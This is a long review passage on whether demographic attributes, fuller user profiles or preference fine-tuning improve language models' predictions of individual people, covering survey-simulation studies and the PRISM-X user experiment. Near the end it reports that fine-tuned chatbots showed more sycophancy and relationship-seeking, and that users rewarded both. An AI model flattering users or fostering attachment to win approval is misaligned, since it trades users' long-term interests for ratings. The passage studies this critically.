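The behaviour came from 50 readers in India, Mexico and the United States, who had marked phrases they found hard to understand in 57 English-language book reviews. GPT-4o and three open-weight models of 8 or 9 billion parameters ranked the three countries by how likely each was to be the reader's. A model scored 1 for putting the right country first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so random guessing would average 0.61.

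Almost all the models beat chance when Pandey and colleagues gave them the pooled marks of all readers from a country on one review, and GPT-4o did best. The models also beat chance with one reader's marks on one review. But when the input was everything one reader had marked across all reviews, scores fell close to chance. Pandey and colleagues take this as a sign of limits to personalisation. The drop is strange, though, because the longer record contains more evidence about the reader and should improve the guesses. With only 50 readers, some of the drop may be noise, and the models may also handle long, mixed lists badly.

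Pandey and colleagues also had the models simulate readers based on their country and favourite genre. The simulated readers agreed with one another more than they agreed with the real readers. For example, every model marked "FDA", the American food and drug regulator, as a difficult phrase, even for readers whose history suggested that they knew American culture well. The three smaller models were generally better at guessing a reader's country from simulated marks than from real ones, as one would expect if the simulations relied on stereotypes that the guessing models shared. GPT-4o was better with the real marks, except when it was given a reader's full record.

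### Swapping profiles, with models from 2026

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) reports the strongest test of whether a model uses information about the person, and the test includes models released in 2026. It used two surveys of Americans, one on economic inequality by the Pew Research Center (1,000 respondents and 63 questions) and one on national identity (1,513 respondents and 27 questions). Each model saw eight of a respondent's answers and had to predict the next one. It also received either no profile, the respondent's own 15 attributes, or those of a randomly chosen respondent. The attributes included religion and income but not political party.

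Wang, Shan and Ku ran eleven open-weight models on both surveys, including Google's Gemma 4, and three commercial ones on the Pew survey. They scored individual predictions with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probability for each option and the truth, counted as 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the rest. It runs from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 2. The commercial models improved or worsened as follows, compared with no profile:

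| Model | With own profile | With another person's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.054 better | 0.009 worse |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (2026) | 0.045 better | 0.036 worse |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 0.014 better | 0.009 worse |

The sizes of Claude's gains and losses can't be compared with those of the GPT models, because Claude had to state its probabilities in words, while the researchers read the GPT models' probabilities directly. But all three models did better with the right profile and worse with the wrong one, so they did use information about the person. This is better evidence than Beck and colleagues had, but the gains are small. For the median open-weight model, the respondent's own profile lowered the score by 3 per cent on the Pew survey and 1 per cent on the other survey.

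The eight earlier answers probably made the profile less useful, since they already contain some of the same information. Wang, Shan and Ku also ran seven open-weight models without the answers, but for these runs they report how well the models matched the whole sample and differences between groups, not individual scores. The study therefore does not show how well the commercial models predict one person from demographics alone. It also does not cover the most powerful models of 2026.

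The runs without earlier answers show that a close match with the whole population can hide a failure to reproduce differences between groups. On the Pew survey, using the respondents' own profiles brought the models' overall spread of answers 10.2 percentage points closer to the real one, and so did using randomly reassigned profiles. But the models reproduced 40 per cent of the clear differences between groups of respondents with their own profiles, and only about 1 per cent with reassigned ones.

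When a profile conflicted with a person's answers, the models mostly followed the profile. People with household incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The median open-weight model predicted a 51-point gap between respondents whose prompts showed these two incomes, even when the incomes belonged to someone else. When the same respondents were grouped by their actual incomes, the predicted gap was 2 points. A regression fitted to real answers also followed the swapped labels, but it made more use of the respondents' earlier answers.

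The models did much worse on attitudes than on circumstances such as stock ownership, savings and debts. With the correct profiles, the median open-weight model reproduced 76 per cent of the group differences in circumstances, but only 22 per cent of those in attitudes. Models sometimes reversed the direction of a difference. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

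Across all questions, the median open-weight model predicted group differences about a fifth of their real size. GPT-6.1 Terra's predicted differences were 64 per cent of the real size, and the larger Gemma 4's were 85 per cent. Occhipinti and colleagues found that models exaggerated group differences on offensiveness, so models can evidently make either mistake, depending on the topic.

### Why the studies disagree

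Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the same kind of output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* by scoring one set of predictions at several levels. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted whether particular raters would find a text offensive, with and without the rater's demographics. Adding demographics raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive labels) for individual raters from 58.7 to 58.9 per cent. But it cut the squared error in predicting the share of all raters who found a text offensive by about 30 per cent, from 0.191 to 0.132.

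The reason is again that averaging cancels out individual differences, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues put into a formula. If n people rate a text, the expected squared error of a predicted average is

model error + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance between people that demographics cannot explain. Suppose this variance is 0.24 and demographics reduce the model's own error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the total falls from 0.27 to 0.26, an improvement of 4 per cent that a study could easily miss. For the average of 30 people, it falls from 0.038 to 0.028, an improvement of 26 per cent.

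This explanation is correct but incomplete, because a population score can also improve when the model learns nothing about any individual. In the earlier example of a group split 60 to 40, a model that varied its answers at random matched the group perfectly but predicted individuals worse than one that always gave the majority answer. *Necessary for What?* shows, by swapping people's profiles, that something similar can happen with surveys. The effect was weaker for GPT-6.1 Terra, which gained only a third as much from another person's profile as from the right one.

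Whether demographic prompts help also depends on the task, so results from one task may not hold for another. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the available attributes on five tasks, with five open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with human ratings using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On toxicity, four of the five models did better with some combination of attributes than with none. Adding LGBTQ status and political affiliation, for example, raised Mistral's kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. On politeness, four of the five did best with no demographics, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

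Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks at one to three attributes and falls when the prompt lists them all. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), which compared models with 15 rounds of Pew surveys, similarly puts the limit at one to two dimensions. But the comparison by Kamruzzaman and colleagues favours short lists, because there are 56 ways to choose three of eight attributes and only one way to choose all eight, and the best of 56 results will tend to beat a single result by luck. The useful attributes also differed from model to model, so a developer could not simply reuse one model's best combination for another.

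The wording of a prompt can change a study's conclusion even when the data, model and attributes stay the same. When Beck and colleagues reworded their prompts without changing the profile, up to 35 per cent of OPT-IML's sentiment labels changed. Rewording prompts without profiles changed about as many labels, so the profile itself was only part of the cause. On one stance dataset, adding profiles in the original wording raised InstructGPT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight, only from 0.51 to 0.52. Averaged over three wordings, adding profiles raised it from 0.38 to 0.52. Lutz, Sen and colleagues, in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, likewise found that the way a prompt introduces a persona can significantly change the results.

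## Whether training or fuller profiles improve the predictions

When a demographic prompt predicts someone's judgments badly, the likely reasons are that the model doesn't know how groups differ or that the attributes contain too little information about the person. Training on people's recorded judgments should teach the model how groups differ, but it can't reduce the variation within groups. Reducing that variation takes a fuller profile, because people who share past answers as well as attributes differ less, on average, than people who share attributes alone.

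### Training on raters' attributes

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether training could supply the missing knowledge. They combined five datasets in which Americans had rated how intimate or how positive tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were, and whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. Together they contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people. The original researchers had recorded raters' backgrounds differently, so Orlikowski's team converted the four attributes shared by all five datasets (age, gender, race and education) to common categories.

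For each task, the researchers trained four versions of Llama 3 8B. The first received only the text. The second also received the rater's attributes, for example "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". The third received the text and an arbitrary number identifying the rater, and the fourth received the text, the number and the attributes. The researchers repeated each training run 30 times with different random seeds to detect small differences.

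They also split the data in two ways. In one test, the texts were new but the model had trained on other ratings by the same people. In the other, the people were new, as when a developer puts a stranger's demographics into a prompt.

For raters the model had seen in training, attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks. The rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding attributes to the number made no substantial difference. For new raters, the gains from both were negligible. Their numbers could not have helped, since the model had never seen them. But if it had learned how age or education relates to ratings, the attributes should still have helped.

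To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of attributes with raters who had a common one. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 raters were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 25 to 29 with a college degree. Every training example with his profile is one of his ratings, so the model can learn his habits, whereas the women's profile mixes the habits of 16 people. Including attributes improved predictions by a large margin for raters with unique profiles, but not consistently for those with common ones. Most of the apparent benefit of demographics therefore came from identifying individual raters.

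Orlikowski and colleagues also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that shape their ratings more strongly. The test on new raters can't rule this out, because the training data contain few other people with the same rare profile.

In the study's test on new raters, the model learned from only 86 people in the safety task and 182 in the intimacy task, so it could easily have missed a small effect of demographics. But attributes didn't help in the sentiment task either, where it learned from 1,036 people. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a contrary result from 2023 by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifiers made them worse than using the text alone. Nobody has explained the difference, which may come from the datasets or from how the models take in the information.

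Training improved accuracy for new raters compared with prompting an untrained model, even when the trained model saw only the text. A developer who compares a trained model that uses demographics with an untrained one could easily credit the demographics with this improvement.

### Training and fuller profiles compared on the same people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues had enough information about their participants to vary both the training and the profile. The study first appeared in 2024, but its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026.

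An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire, and they played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the questionnaires and games, which shows how consistent each person's responses were.

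Claude had to answer as each participant, using one of five kinds of information. Park and colleagues withheld the participant's answer to the question being predicted, and dropped survey questions that substantially overlapped with other questions or with the interview. The results were:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error on personality traits (scale of 1 to 5) | Error in economic games (scale of 0 to 1) |
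|---|---|---|---|
| Most common or average answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Predictions from demographics were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, even though the demographics included political ideology. In a check on 200 participants, Claude's predictions from demographics matched the answers it gave without any information about the person 75 per cent of the time, but matched the person's real answers only 61 per cent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, its predictions matched the no-information answers 64 per cent of the time and the real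 answers 73 per cent of the time.

Park and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would predict. With demographics alone, it matched 62.2 per cent of new participants' survey answers. With full profiles of interviews and survey answers, it matched 75.2 per cent. These scores were about 3 and 16 percentage points higher, respectively, than giving everyone the most common answer.

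Both versions were trained on the same people's answers to the same questions and differed only in the information they were given about each person, so missing knowledge of group differences can't explain that gap. This comparison is stronger evidence than the rating tasks because it shows that the same training method works well when the profile contains enough information. Training on more people might improve predictions from demographics a little, since each round used only about 840.

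Training also improved predictions made from full profiles. With these profiles, Qwen matched 69.0 per cent of answers before training and about 6 points more afterwards. A conventional statistical method that combined many decision trees reached 72.6 per cent using demographics and the other survey answers. Claude's result with full profiles was almost the same, although it had no training on other participants' answers.

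Interviews help partly because the model can look up some answers in them. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to roughly another four in ten. For example, when a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

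A profile also doesn't need to be very long. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, so the shortened interviews kept about three quarters of the gain over demographics. Turning the interviews into bullet points lowered accuracy to 68.7 per cent, so how participants spoke contributed little.

### Choosing the right details

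Even a few past opinions can be more useful than a demographic profile. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, used the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled, and sampled 100 respondents for each of 15 topics. They treated a fifth of a respondent's answers on a topic as known and had text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, predict the others. In some prompts they included only the known opinions closest in meaning to the new question, as measured by a separate model. The share of answers predicted exactly was:

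| Information in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| 3 most relevant opinions | 51% |
| 8 most relevant opinions | 52% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 opinions | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and 8 most relevant opinions | 54% |

Three relevant opinions improved predictions twice as much as demographics and ideology together. Once the model had eight relevant opinions, demographics and ideology added only two more points. This is consistent with the small gains from profiles in Wang, Shan and Ku's test. The absolute figures are out of date, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that individual answers still help current models more than demographics do.

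Hwang and colleagues also found that pairs of people with the same demographics agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of around 0.5. They take this as evidence that demographics are not enough. The result shows that people with the same profile often disagree, but without the same figure for people with different profiles, we can't tell how much shared demographics contributed to their agreement.

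Adding a person's past opinions does not always improve the predictions. On questions about guns, adding the eight most relevant opinions raised accuracy from 51 to 63 per cent, but on questions about automation, accuracy fell from 49 to 48. In one case, a Black Democrat had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. Given that answer, the model wrongly predicted that they would also reject the description "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement". It had predicted correctly when given only the person's demographics and ideology.

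A developer therefore has to decide which details to include. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared six ways of choosing them. They had six open-weight Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, predict answers to 20 questions from each of four large surveys from the United States and Germany. Each profile had five attributes drawn from the survey's other questions, including those about people's behaviour and attitudes.

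The best selection methods used the survey data. One selected the five answers that correlated most strongly with the answer to the target question, and the other selected those that were most useful for predicting it in a statistical model. Both worked better than asking the language model which attributes mattered. The language models' selections also varied between runs. The largest Llama model selected its most common attribute for a question 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with only about 15 per cent for the smallest models.

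Profiles helped most on questions that divided people, such as whether same-sex relations are wrong. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model can do well without a profile by giving that answer, and extra details may lead it to predict a different one.

Fröhling and colleagues did not examine which attributes the methods selected, so we can't tell from the study how often age, gender or race made the top five. They also did not test those three attributes as a separate set, and they refer to Park and colleagues for evidence on basic demographics. Their main finding is that an attribute's relevance to the question matters, whatever its type.

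They also measured success only for the population, by comparing the predicted distribution of answers with the real one. Wang, Shan and Ku showed, by swapping profiles, that such gains need not extend to individuals. A chatbot developer could use the best selection methods only with data that link users' attributes to the preferences in question.

### When longer profiles add little

Some researchers build "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on long records of their answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides such records for 2,058 Americans. The survey has 14 demographic questions, 279 from personality tests, 85 from cognitive tests, and many more about economic choices and prices, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

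With a participant's record in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini predicted answers on 17 tasks with an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent. This was 87.7 per cent as accurate as predicting participants' answers from those they had given earlier to the same questions. Presenting the record in other ways gave similar or slightly worse results, and training the model on 500 examples gave an accuracy of 69.6 per cent.

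Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, because nobody should expect a model to predict answers that people don't repeat, but it can make weak predictions look impressive. In Park and colleagues' study, predicting the most common answer to each survey question for every participant would score 75 per cent on this scale, without any information about individuals.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used the same records to test how much the long profiles contributed. Twins with the complete record had an average accuracy of 74.8 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for twins with only the 14 demographic items, which include party and ideology. The difference was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 62.9 per cent. On a second measure, however, the full profiles did markedly better than demographics alone.

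Park and colleagues found a gain of 12 points from fuller profiles, while this comparison found almost none. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Random guessing scored 35 per cent on Park and colleagues' survey and 62.9 per cent here, so there was less room here for one method to stand out. The content of the profiles probably matters too. Park and colleagues' participants had talked about their lives and answered questions about their attitudes, both of which are closely related to the survey being predicted. The hundreds of answers to personality and cognitive tests in the twins' profiles may have been less relevant to their tasks.

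The results of Park and colleagues' economic games support this explanation. Fuller profiles did not reduce the error, and no prompt did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The correlation between predicted and real choices fell from 0.56 with demographics to between 0.45 and 0.50 with interviews, survey answers or both. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money is at stake. Participants' paragraphs about themselves did not help with the survey either, presumably because they were too short or covered the wrong things.

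The largest advantage for short profiles comes from marketing. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) had models play various customers and predict whether a company's social media post would get high or low engagement, then averaged the predictions. Predictions using only an age and gender were right 61.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52.7 per cent for automatically generated customer profiles and 50.7 per cent for profiles defined by experts. In a similar test with marketing emails, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with age and gender alone and 58.6 per cent with the generated profiles.

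Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured how far apart different personas were in the models' internal representations. In one Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, personas became more alike as they gained detail, with the average distance falling from 14.4 for those with an age and gender to 5.9 for the most detailed ones. This similarity could explain the worse predictions, although the distance doesn't measure accuracy.

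However, these customers were invented, and the models were predicting the response of a whole audience. The study is good evidence that made-up detail can do harm, but we can't conclude much from it about whether true information about a real user would help, since an invented career or hobby can't reduce uncertainty about what that user wants.

### Stated preferences and personality traits

Users' likes and dislikes may be more useful to a chatbot than their views on guns or the economy. But a stated preference on one subject helps predict a preference on another only if the two are related. In *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether personality traits could link such preferences.

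Their dataset, PACIFIC, contains 1,200 preference statements on 20 topics, such as home cooking and personal finance. Each statement comes with a question and four possible answers, only one of which suits the person described. For example, someone who enjoys live music only in a standing area close to the stage should be advised to buy a pass for the area in front of the stage at their next festival. The statements are also labeled for high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The concert statement counts as a sign of high extraversion.

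Gemma 3 4B, a small model, answered 200 questions with different information in the prompt. No prompt contained a statement that directly revealed the answer.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.75% |
| Five preferences reflecting various traits | 29.25% |
| Five preferences reflecting the trait relevant to the question | 63% |
| The same five, plus two reflecting other traits | 61.75% |
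| The same five, each labelled with its trait | 76% |
| Trait labels for the user and the answers, without the preferences | 37.75% |

The study's main result, the rise from 29.25 to 76 per cent, comes from synthetic data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the preferences, questions and answers and assigned the trait scores. Zhao and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the right answer reflected the same trait as the preference and the wrong answers did not. The link between personality and choice is therefore built into the test. Human checkers agreed with the labels in 95 per cent of a sample of 200 cases, which supports the labels but doesn't show that real people's preferences follow their traits this closely.

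The best results also depended on knowing which trait mattered for each question, which Zhao and colleagues took from the dataset's labels. A real assistant would not have those labels. When a search system had to find suitable preferences on its own, accuracy was 30.25 per cent, and training the system raised it to 43 per cent. The traits alone were not very useful, and most of the accuracy came from the written preferences, so the experiment doesn't support replacing what a user has said with a personality profile.

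Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) looked at preferences and training together in *WikiPersonas*, using 50 famous people. GPT-4 judged which of several answers each person would prefer, based on public information about that person. Adding examples or a description of these preferences to the prompt of Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, changed its results only slightly. The results improved on questions chosen to divide people, such as political ones, but got worse on questions specific to the person.

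After training on many people's preferences, the model used such descriptions better, including for people who were not in the training data. Training seems to have taught the model how to apply information about a person, much as it improved Qwen's use of full profiles in Park and colleagues' study. Without training, prompting with a good description of someone's preferences helped more than giving the person's name, even though the model should have been able to recall the same public facts from the name.

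Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices 78 per cent of the time. But the annotators, like GPT-4, judged from each celebrity's public image, and Tang and colleagues did not ask any of the 50 celebrities which answers they preferred.

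## An experiment in which real users judged the answers

The tests so far compared a model's guesses with answers people had already given. In PRISM-X, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues instead showed chatbots' replies to participants from the 2023 PRISM study and asked them which ones they liked.

### The original data

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in November and December 2023. They recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They sought 300 people in each of Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies to cover the rest of the world. White, Western and highly educated people were still over-represented.

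Participants first completed a survey of standard demographic questions. They also wrote short instructions for how an AI model should behave, and a description of their own values. They then held up to six conversations with chat models: two on any topic, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. In each, the participant wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated every answer on the slider. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each later turn. The researchers told all the models to keep their answers within 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings.

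The dataset therefore links people's demographics to their stated preferences and their actual choices, so researchers can personalise a model for the same person in several ways. But it records few choices per person. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of personalisation from small amounts of data, reports an average of 19.5 examples per participant.

### Training a model on preferences

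Two of the models in the new experiment had learned from these choices through preference fine-tuning. Both started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each training example consists of a message x, an answer y₁ that a participant preferred, and an answer y₂ that they liked less. The method adjusts the model's weights to reduce

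loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the model being trained. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as an estimate of the probability that the participant prefers y₁. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the original.

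Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are 0 and the estimate is 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. With β at 0.5, as in this experiment, the estimate rises to 0.67 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41. Over thousands of examples, the model learns to favour the kinds of answers that participants favoured.

For the first fine-tuned model, the researchers pooled everyone's choices. This model receives no information about who is typing. The second model receives a user embedding, a set of learned numbers that the system places in front of the message. The embedding takes up the space of ten tokens but doesn't correspond to any words. The system builds it as a weighted mixture,

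e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀

in which the ten components V₁ to V₁₀ are the same for everybody and only the ten weights belong to the individual. Training adjusts the components, the weights and the language model together. Half of the training objective uses the person's own embedding and half uses a generic one, so the model also learns preferences that most people share.

This process uses no age, gender or other demographic attribute. The embedding could capture a preference for blunt answers, for example, even if the person had never stated it. The drawback is that neither the user nor the developer can read the embedding.

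### The blinded comparison

In September 2025, 530 of the original participants returned. They had been born in 52 countries and lived in 32. The share who used a chatbot daily had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent. When shown the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences, although nearly half made some edits when invited to. Whether their preferences had changed matters because the prompts and the training both relied on the 2023 data. A few of the demographic details in the prompts may also have been out of date, for example if someone had since retired.

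Each participant compared four models:

- the generic Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it
- the model fine-tuned on pooled preferences
- the model fine-tuned with per-user embeddings
- a prompted model, which had no training on PRISM but received a written description of the participant.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the prompted model. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its prompt contained either the demographic line alone or that line plus the participant's written instructions and a GPT-4o profile summarising their past choices. The other three models received a basic prompt with no personal information. All the prompts asked for answers of around 50 words.

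Participants completed the procedure once in each of four conversation domains. Three were the original domains: an open choice of subject, personal values, and controversy. The fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new, so the fine-tuned models had not been trained on it. Each time, the participant wrote one opening message and saw the four models' answers side by side under labels such as "Model A". The order and labels were shuffled so that participants couldn't tell which model was which. They picked the answer they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and stating how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

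Every participant judged all four models, so differences in how generously people rate don't distort the comparison between models. These differences could still affect comparisons between the four versions of the prompted model, since each participant saw only one version.

### Which models participants preferred

The prompted model did worst:

| Model | Chosen after first answer | Odds ratio for that choice | Odds ratio for top rank after conversation | Rating compared with generic |
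|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned per user | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.78 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.61 |

If participants had picked at random, each model would have received 25 per cent of the first choices. The odds ratios compare each model with the generic one. A value of 0.80 means that for every 100 times participants chose the generic model, they chose the prompted one about 80 times. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first choice runs from 0.70 to 0.92, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

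The penalty is real but small. Kirk and colleagues estimate from the full rankings that participants would place the prompted model above the generic one in 43 per cent of cases. The rating penalty of 3.61 points is about a sixth of the typical variation in one person's ratings, which is around 22 points after allowing for the model, the domain and how generously that person usually rates. Participants' hypothetical bids were 22 cents a week lower for the prompted model, compared with an average bid of $2.96 across all models.

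Technical failures do not explain the result. In about 7 per cent of conversations, a model failed to produce an answer at some point. The researchers tried six ways of handling these failures, including dropping everyone who encountered one, and the odds ratio for the prompted model's first answers stayed between 0.78 and 0.81.

Participants also found the prompted model less personalised than the generic one, even though only the prompted model had a written description of the user. They rated it 3.88 points lower on how likely it was to know their preferences. Perhaps it made little visible use of the description, or used it in ways that participants did not recognise as personal.

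Fine-tuning on pooled preferences gave most of the benefit of fine-tuning per user. The per-user model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each model first was not. Shared preferences therefore seem to have mattered more than individual ones, at least with so few examples from each person. The gap might widen with more examples. Kim and colleagues report that their method correctly predicted about 70 per cent of one PRISM participant's choices after learning from 50 examples, more than twice the average number available.

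Kirk and colleagues argue that the embeddings captured individual preferences beyond a liking for long answers, because the per-user model kept an advantage over the generic model when they controlled for length. But the pooled model also kept an advantage on two of the three measures. With length controlled, the per-user model's rating advantage was 3.26 points and the pooled model's was 2.54, and both had an odds ratio of 1.19 for the top rank. A condition in which participants received somebody else's embedding would have tested the claim more directly, but the experiment didn't include one.

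A preference for the fine-tuned models does not mean they served people better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored half a point higher than the others on sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour more like a friend's than a tool's. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even among conversations of equal length. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on such judgments may strengthen behaviour that harms users over time.

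### The demographic prompt on its own

The headline figures for prompting combine all four versions of the prompted model, only two of which used demographics alone. To see how the demographic prompt itself did, one has to use the breakdown in the paper's appendix. The figures below are calculations from its regression estimates, and all of them are approximate:

| Model | Chosen after first answer | Average rating |
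|---|---|---|
| 8B, demographics | 21% | 57 |
| 8B, preference summary | 18% | 58 |
| 70B, demographics | 14% | 51 |
| 70B, preference summary | 15% | 52 |
| Generic 8B, all participants | 22% | 59 |

The first figure, for example, comes from the odds of choosing the prompted model rather than any of the other three. These odds were 0.22 for the 8B model with a summary, and replacing the summary with demographics multiplied them by 1.23, the odds ratio. That gives odds of 0.27, which is a probability of 0.27/1.27, or 21 per cent.

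On first answers, the 8B model did about as well with a demographic prompt as without one. About 130 participants saw the prompted version, in some 530 trials, so the margin of error is at least three or four percentage points, and the prompt could have helped or hurt slightly. After the full conversations, the prompted version looks slightly worse. A similar calculation suggests that participants ranked it first in 15 to 17 per cent of trials, compared with about 20 per cent for the generic model. The appendix doesn't report a direct test of either difference.

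The type of prompt made no significant difference on any of these measures. Ratings were 0.91 points lower with demographics alone than with the preference summary, with a confidence interval from 3.71 points lower to 1.90 points higher. Model size had a significant effect on every measure except the final choice of a favourite. Participants rated the 70B model 6 points lower than the 8B model, and the odds that they would choose its first answer were 30 per cent lower.

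Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between the versions as minimal and mostly report the combined result. The type of prompt did make little difference, but the gap between the model sizes is about as large as the per-user model's advantage over the generic one. The 70B versions account for most of the overall drop in ratings with prompting.

A footnote in the paper, however, reports average ratings of 52 for the demographic prompt and 59 for the summary, which would mean that the summary worked much better. These numbers don't fit the regression, in which the two types of prompt differ by less than a point. They are close to the averages for the two model sizes, about 52 for 70B and 58 for 8B, so the labels may have been mixed up. The regression doesn't support what the footnote implies, that demographics failed and richer information did nearly as well as the generic model.

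The experiment can't show why the larger model did worse, because it didn't include a 70B model with the basic prompt. Participants may have disliked how the 70B model used their information, or its answers in general, perhaps because a larger model follows a word limit more strictly. The generic and fine-tuned models all had 8 billion parameters, so only the 8B versions of the prompted model can be compared with a generic model of the same size.

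### Why the prompted answers lost

Participants preferred longer answers, and the prompted models wrote the shortest ones. Their first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned models. An English word averages about six characters, including the space, so the generic model's answers were near the 50-word limit and the fine-tuned models' answers tended to exceed it.

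Among answers with similar scores on the traits that GPT-5.4 rated, an extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the first choice by 1.57. At that rate, being 44 characters shorter would alone produce an odds ratio of about 0.82, close to the 0.80 observed in the experiment. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length in the regressions, the odds ratio for the prompted model rose to 0.98 for the first choice and 1.00 for the top rank, so neither penalty remained. The rating penalty shrank from 3.61 to 1.96 points but was still significant.

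Controlling for length needs care, because the prompt may have made the answers shorter. If a developer adds a description of the user and the model becomes terse, the user still gets a worse answer. Length also correlates with content, since a longer answer has room for more detail. GPT-5.4 scored the prompted models' answers as the least specific of the four, and specificity was the trait that best predicted high ratings. The low specificity scores are surprising, because the scoring guide counted tailoring to the user's context as part of specificity.

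Blatant stereotyping was probably not the reason. GPT-5.4, which was given the user's profile, also scored how much the answers relied on stereotypes about that user. At least 99 per cent of conversations received the lowest possible score, and the researchers dropped the measure. Answers of 50 words may leave little room for stereotypes, and this check would miss small shifts in tone or advice.

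The experiment can't show whether the attributes did any harm, because the instruction to tailor may also have changed the answers. No participants received answers based on another person's demographics, which would have helped separate the two effects. Wang, Shan and Ku's survey tests included such a swap, but they measured predictions of people's answers, not how much people liked a reply.

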